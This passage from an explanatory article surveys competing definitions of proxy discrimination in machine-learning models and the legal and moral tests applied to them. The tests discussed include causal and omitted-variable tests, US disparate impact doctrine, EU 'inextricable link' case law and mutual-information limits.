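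Kilbertus and colleagues think that a model with this kind of cancellation does not discriminate by proxy, and their repair procedure deliberately creates it. Suppose that living in a certain district raises a person's savings by $2,000, and that a model awards 10 points for each $1,000 saved. Living there then adds 20 points to a person's score through savings. To cancel this effect, the procedure gives the model the person's district and subtracts 20 points from residents' scores. But changing only the district on an application now changes the score. If the district is closely enough associated with race, an auditor using the definition of Datta and colleagues would flag the correction as proxy use.

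Neither test is stricter in every case. If a model uses only X₁, and X₁ is a copy of P, then P has a total effect but no influence, because holding X₁ fixed blocks P's only route to the output. The 2017 search would probably still find the problem, because X₁ has the same association with T as P does.

The causal approach needs a correct causal graph, a limitation that Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. If the analyst has the wrong graph, or if the district's effect on savings changes, the cancellation fails. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a weaker notion, potential proxy discrimination, which requires only a path from T through a proxy to the output. A model can meet this condition even if it doesn't use the proxy it receives.

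Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be a descendant of its target. In the example, Walmart wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs, so it favours people who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low costs, so the first predicts the second without either causing the other. One could reply that the real target is health, and that willingness to gather carts is a descendant of it, but then the verdict depends on how the auditor describes the target, even though the employer's conduct is the same.

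Definitions can also disagree when decisions are random. A lender might flip a fair coin for each applicant, approving people from the north of town on heads and people from the south on tails. For any given flip, changing an applicant's address from one side of town to the other reverses the decision, but every applicant has a 50 percent chance of approval. An auditor who compares single decisions would find that the lender uses the address, while one who compares chances of approval would find that it doesn't. Tschantz associates the first comparison with fairness to individuals and the second with fairness to groups.

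### Use because of capacity

None of these definitions depends on why a feature was useful. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz make that reason central in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They count a neutral-looking practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from its disparate impact on a protected group. In Tschantz's terms, this is capacity-induced use.

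Their example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Suppose that half of the group's members carry such a variant, compared with a tenth of other customers, and that 40 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers make a claim, whether or not they belong to the group. Then 25 percent of members make a claim, compared with 13 percent of other customers, so membership helps the insurer predict claims. It helps only because members are more likely to carry a variant, so once the insurer knows who carries one, membership adds nothing to the prediction.

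The same policy probably harms black customers disproportionately, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination by race, because membership would presumably predict claims just as well among customers of the same race. The strength of their definition is that it distinguishes a trait that predicts by standing in for a protected trait from one that merely correlates with it. It also gives sensible results for the sickle-cell test and the gym exits, since neither prediction works by revealing race or sex.

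Prince and Schwarcz allow for both intentional and unintentional proxy discrimination. A bank that avoids black neighbourhoods to avoid black customers uses a proxy knowingly. An insurer whose software searches for whatever predicts claims may never learn that the software is using a proxy for genetic risk. Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when a protected trait predicts the target and the available neutral data cannot capture the reason more directly. If the insurer removes obvious proxies, such as family history, the software will find less obvious ones in people's television or spending habits.

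It is hard to establish why a feature is useful. Insurers use credit information because it predicts claims. It might predict them because it reveals income, if poorer customers are more likely to claim for losses only slightly above their deductible. Or it might reveal how careful people are, an explanation that Prince and Schwarcz say much of the evidence supports. The insurer's formula and its effect on poor customers would be the same either way, but only under the first explanation would the insurer be engaging in proxy discrimination by income.

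### The omitted-variable test

One way to settle such questions is to train a model with and without the protected attribute and compare how much it relies on the suspected proxy. Suppose zip code has a weight of 0.6 in a model without race. If the weight falls to 0.1 when race is added, most of zip code's usefulness seems to have come from race. If it stays near 0.6, the model is probably using zip code for other reasons. Economists call the underlying problem omitted variable bias, in which the weight on an included variable partly reflects the effect of a missing one.

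Tschantz shows how the test can fail when two features are equally predictive. Suppose X₂ determines X₁, X₁ determines the outcome to be predicted, Y, and all three are always equal. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 1 on one feature gives a penalty of 1, while 0.5 on each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the algorithm splits the weight evenly. An auditor who suspects that X₁ is a proxy for X₂ trains a model on X₁ alone and finds a weight of 1. Adding X₂ reduces that weight to 0.5, which seems to confirm the suspicion. But an auditor who suspects that X₂ is a proxy for X₁ gets the same result, so only knowledge of the subject can show which feature is the proxy.

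Lasso regression is worse because it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which is 1 whether the algorithm splits the weight between the features or puts it all on one. The weights are therefore unstable, and either feature may end up with a weight of zero.

### What remains undefined

The standard mathematics of causation describes how one variable affects another, but Tschantz's last three elements require an account of how one relation brings about another. The only earlier work Tschantz could find on this subject was a 1996 analysis of functional explanations in evolutionary biology.

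Tschantz sketches an experiment to test for consequential use. A researcher randomly assigns many data sets to two groups, removes zip code from the data sets in one group and runs the model on all of them. If scores are correlated with race in significantly fewer of the data sets without zip code, the use of zip code causes the correlation. The result might depend on whether the researcher deletes zip code, marks it as missing or replaces it with an average. It might also depend on whether the researcher retrains the model. Removing zip code might eliminate the racial gap in the original model's scores, but a retrained model might use another proxy and restore the gap. The use of zip code would then be consequential for the original model but not for the algorithm that produced it.

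A similar experiment for capacity-induced use would give an algorithm some data sets in which zip code predicts race and others in which it does not. But there are many ways to measure zip code's capacity to predict race and no standard way to remove it. The experiment would also miss a decision-maker who deliberately chose an algorithm that exploits proxies. For substitution, the researcher would check whether withholding race causes the use of zip code. Tschantz leaves the mathematical definition of all three to future work. Nobody in this literature has yet made Prince and Schwarcz's definition fully precise, though it gives the most sensible answers in the hard cases.

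### A useful term without a cutoff

Tschantz concludes that no subset of the seven elements is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better when more of the elements hold, when they hold more strongly and when the attributes involved are more sensitive, but there is no firm cutoff. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, likewise calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious".

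Tschantz therefore suspects that research which tries to define, catch and eliminate proxy discrimination as such is misusing the concept. Such research must either adopt an artificially narrow definition, which would deserve a different name, or forbid almost all classification. The term arose largely as a complaint about how hard it is to avoid unequal outcomes in machine learning. Tschantz thinks it is still useful for raising a cluster of concerns, but not enough on its own to determine which models to prohibit.

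Datta and colleagues (2017) could best answer Tschantz with points from their own papers, though these were not published as a reply to him. They already concede that their definition is incomplete. They call what their search detects "proxy use", and call it proxy discrimination only if the oracle rejects it, so they do not rely on the mathematics alone to decide which models to prohibit.

The oracle handles the examples of harmless proxies well, since it could allow the gym to use locker rooms to predict exits. It works less well where the definition is too narrow, because it judges only what the search finds. If an auditor were checking only for sex discrimination, the oracle would probably never review the firm that rejects pregnant applicants. Even when the search finds a proxy, it does not show why that step was useful to the algorithm, which Prince and Schwarcz would most want to know.

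## What makes proxy discrimination wrong or illegal

An auditor who finds a proxy still has to decide whether anyone did wrong by using it. This is easy when a landlord screens applicants by zip code out of hostility to black tenants. Tschantz reports general agreement that using proxies in this way is wrong, and it is often illegal. It is harder to judge an employer or insurer that unintentionally uses a proxy for an acceptable purpose, perhaps without knowing it. Writers disagree about whether the wrong in that case lies in the outcome, the process that led to it, or the decision-maker's intention, and they emphasize different elements on Tschantz's list.

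### Outcomes

Many American laws forbid discrimination that would be profitable. Insurers used to discriminate against victims of domestic violence because these customers faced a greater risk of death, injury and property damage, and many states banned this anyway. Prince and Schwarcz argue that theories about bad motives cannot explain such laws. An insurer that only wants to reduce claims bears the victims no ill will, and it is hard to accuse of lazy stereotyping if it has no more direct way to get information about their risk. They conclude that these laws must rest mainly on the outcomes they prevent, such as a woman being unable to buy life insurance because she reported her partner.

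If software infers the same history from other data and charges the same people more, the ban has failed, whatever the insurer knew. Feldman and colleagues, in a paper on disparate impact that Tschantz quotes, similarly read *Griggs* to mean that using a proxy is no different from using T if the effect is the same. Tschantz thinks this argument favours two elements: bottom line impact (decisions differ by group) and consequential use (they differ because the model uses the proxy).

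The argument does not fit well with Prince and Schwarcz's own definition. Under that definition, the life insurer in the Facebook example discriminates by proxy against carriers of BRCA variants but not against black customers. The prices hurt both groups, so someone who cared only about outcomes would have no obvious reason to distinguish between them. Tschantz observes that arguments from outcomes seem to make proxies a reason to reform disparate impact law rather than a separate kind of discrimination.

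### Business necessity and unexplained models

An employment disparate impact case has up to three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then argue that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity.

Predictive models usually pass the second stage because they are built to find what predicts the employer's goal. The law professor Pauline Kim, whom Tschantz quotes, calls it "tautological" to ask whether such a model correlates with the job. The third stage is also difficult for the plaintiff, who must improve on a model that was optimised for accuracy. Prince and Schwarcz think the doctrine still works against deliberate discriminators, because a plaintiff can expose their business reasons as a pretext.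 It therefore works worst against unintentional discrimination, which machine learning makes common.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, propose a stricter test. They present it as a fictional court opinion about a police department in an imaginary state populated entirely by animals, where discrimination by species counts as discrimination by race. The department deletes species from its personnel files and trains a model on everything else, down to officers' favourite songs, to predict a performance index. The opinion gives four officers as a representative sample:

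| Officer | Diet | Performance index | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average, since officers who score 100 have an average index of 100 and those who score 150 have an average of 150. Across the four officers, the correlation between score and performance is about 0.45, which might satisfy a court that requires only correlation. But the score contains no information beyond whether an officer eats meat. With the department's cutoff of 120, the model would accept an applicant like Bert and reject one like Charles, who is better at the job.

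A department that openly hired only carnivores would be breaking the law, however strongly species correlated with job performance. Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that an employer may not do indirectly what it may not do directly, and that inferring species and then selecting by it amounts to selecting by species. In their story, nobody knows whether the model does this. They put the burden of proof on the employer, which has the data and chose the model. Once the plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer would have to show that the scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it. Running speed would pass easily, because faster officers catch more suspects. A taste for up-tempo songs would pass only with evidence of a causal link, for example that such music motivates officers to exercise. Home address would fail if it predicted performance only by revealing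 species.

This is an argument about process, and Tschantz links it to capacity-induced use, in which a model uses a proxy because the proxy can stand in for T. The argument can permit very unequal outcomes. The fictional court lets the department promote officers by the performance index itself, even though herbivores score 50 points lower on average and the gap may result from past discrimination. With a cutoff of 170, only Denise would be promoted. Grimmelmann and Westreich accept this because the index measures how well officers do the job. For anyone who thinks the wrong lies in the outcome, herbivores are excluded just the same.

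The test is also unclear about mixed cases. An address might reveal both an applicant's species and how quickly they could get to work. The opinion condemns a model that selects "purely" by species, whereas Prince and Schwarcz require only that a proxy's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. Most real features probably fall between these standards.

### Innocent users

In a 1997 article that Tschantz summarises, Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn the unknowing use of a proxy. They think the law forbids even rational uses of race both to catch irrational uses and to stop open use of race from reinforcing negative attitudes. Neither reason applies well to a hidden proxy that is predictive. A school that adopts a successful admissions rule, unaware that it works through race, is not acting out of bias, and nobody sees race being used.

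They admit that "placing a premium on ignorance is an uncomfortable constitutional position". They also expect the school's innocence to end once it learns why its rule works, because keeping the rule then seems morally the same as choosing it knowingly. Even then, they leave open whether the school may keep using the rule, since a government cannot always both ignore race and act rationally.

Tschantz concludes that, on this view, auditors should focus on intentional proxy discrimination. But intending to use a proxy is not wrong in itself. Tschantz takes an example from the law professor Deborah Hellman, in which a law firm recruits from the top 10 percent of a class to reach people who will be effective lawyers. Hellman calls this proxy discrimination too, so the moral objection has to depend on which group the firm is trying to reach or avoid.

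Grimmelmann and Westreich object on practical grounds that making an employer's knowledge decisive would discourage employers from examining models that seem to work. Their test ignores what the employer knew. Ignoring it seems right for a rule about when an employer must stop using a model, although knowledge could still matter for blame or punishment.

American constitutional law requires a discriminatory purpose. Swisher writes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, 2026) that the Supreme Court has held that even foreseeable harm to a group is not enough if the decision-maker acted despite the harm, not because of it. Swisher also describes the lawsuit of Derek Mobley, a black job applicant over 40 with a disability, who received more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's screening software. The court dismissed his claims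 of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when the essay appeared.

### Whether the final numbers settle the matter

Even within disparate impact law, authorities differ about which outcome counts. Suppose 100 black and 100 white candidates take a test, and 50 of the black and 80 of the white candidates pass. The employer then hires 40 people from each group. The test has a disparate impact, but the final hiring rates are equal.

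The federal employment commission would not bring this case, because under the policy Tschantz reports, it sues only when the disparity also appears in the bottom line. In Tschantz's terms, it requires capacity, proxy use and bottom line impact. But the policy does not bind private plaintiffs. Tschantz cites *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that they can make an initial case without a disparity in the final numbers. One of the 50 black candidates who failed the test could therefore sue, and the employer would have to defend the test. The commission's policy is a sensible way to choose cases, but equal totals do little to help a candidate whom an unjustified test excluded.

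### Inextricable links in European law

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, some proxies are illegal as direct discrimination, the rough counterpart of disparate treatment. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and an employer generally cannot justify it, even with a good business reason. Weerts and colleagues, in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, use two of Tschantz's elements, capacity and proxy use, to explain when an algorithm might discriminate directly. The capacity must amount to an inextricable link with T, like the one the European Court of Justice found between pregnancy and sex in *Dekker*. The proxy must also have a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main cause.

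British courts look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone disadvantaged by the criterion has the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay. The rule counted as direct discrimination even though it did not disadvantage every man.

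The British test requires a perfect association in only one direction. If p is the value of P that leads to worse treatment and t is the protected group, Pr[T = t ∣ P = p] must be 1, but Pr[P = p ∣ T = t] can be small. The test therefore catches the firm that rejects pregnant applicants, because it requires only that the people rejected for pregnancy be women. The two-way measure of Datta and colleagues misses this case.

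The European court's approach is looser. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. That ban might also affect people who wear large political signs, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. Weerts and colleagues suggest that courts often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for T, but concede that the case law provides no reliable test.

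A strong association is therefore not enough. In the Adult census data, everyone whose native country is Laos is listed as Asian or Pacific Islander by race. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link, partly because there are only 23 such people and partly because the European court has refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth. By contrast, they think the entries "husband" and "wife" are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, even though the relationship field as a whole scores only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1.

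Machine learning adds a further problem, because features that are not proxies on their own can form one in combination. Suppose that a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. Having attended the school does not reveal a person's sex, but having attended it and being above a certain age may reveal it perfectly. Courts have yet to decide how complicated a combination they will accept as a proxy. Proxies that are only statistically linked to T, as zip codes usually are to race, generally fall under indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify.

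### Choosing a definition in America

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race, so choosing a definition is a political and moral decision. American courts have treated location and ancestry as racial proxies, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges and certain hairstyles associated with race. Programmers now make similar choices with little legal supervision.

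The article also questions whether anyone can cleanly separate race from its proxies. In the 1920s, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and could therefore become a citizen. The question before it mentioned Thind's caste, ancestry and birthplace. If officials have used such facts to decide a person's race, it is odd to treat those facts as mere proxies for race. The argument is convincing for race but applies less well to pregnancy, which a doctor can establish without relying on such proxies.

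Swisher would instead have lawmakers limit the mutual information between a model's output and T, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Suppose that a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 black applicants. The mutual information between recommendation and race is about 0.278 bits, out of a possible 1. Under the 0.1-bit limit that Swisher offers as an illustration, the law would presume proxy discrimination. The employer would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists, which is much harder than showing business necessity.

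Swisher says this test captures proxy discrimination directly, but in Tschantz's terms it measures only bottom line impact. The masked loan model would pass with a score of 0 because it approves half of each racial group. The test also works poorly for employers that hire a small share of their applicants. If a firm hired 50 of 500 white applicants and none of 500 black applicants, the mutual information would be only about 0.05 bits. The firm would pass at Swisher's illustrative limit but fail the 80 percent rule. Swisher says agencies and courts could calibrate the limit over time, but any single limit will still treat selective and unselective employers differently.

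Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* combines capacity with use in a measure called "proxy power," which depends on how closely a model's variables correlate with T and how much they contribute to predicting the outcome. If two loan models are equally accurate and race indirectly explains 8 percent of the variation in repayment through the first but 5 percent through the second, the lender should use the second. Unlike the 2017 search, this measure can capture the combined effect of many weak proxies, though Fagan warns that simply adding up their effects can produce errors. The comparison works best when the models are equally accurate. Otherwise someone must decide how much accuracy to give up, and Fagan suggests lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

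A different approach is to list the information that decision-makers may use. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may base premiums on only four factors: family size, area, age and smoking. Prince and Schwarcz note that age and smoking are still proxies for health, but legislators chose to allow them. Such a list avoids the need to identify every proxy in advance, but makes machine learning almost useless for setting prices. It also covers only the decisions it was written for, and insurers have arguably responded by designing benefits and marketing to put off people likely to be ill.

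Federal agencies have moved away from regulating unequal outcomes. According to Swisher, the housing department proposed in January 2026 to drop its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. The debate over university admissions is about intent instead. When the Supreme Court struck down race-based admissions in 2023, it repeated that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". In *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, a Pacific Legal Foundation article, Culver (2025) complains that schools and public bodies responded by using zip code and income as proxies for race. The institutions accused in this dispute are typically trying to preserve diversity.

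Under this notion of a proxy, a university's use of zip codes can be lawful or unlawful depending on why it uses them. Fagan suggests how a court might infer the reason. Suppose that some high schools are so segregated that attending one almost perfectly reveals an applicant's race. If grades and test scores already serve the university's academic purpose, and the high school adds only information about race, then a university that knows this and still uses the high school has few innocent explanations for doing so.
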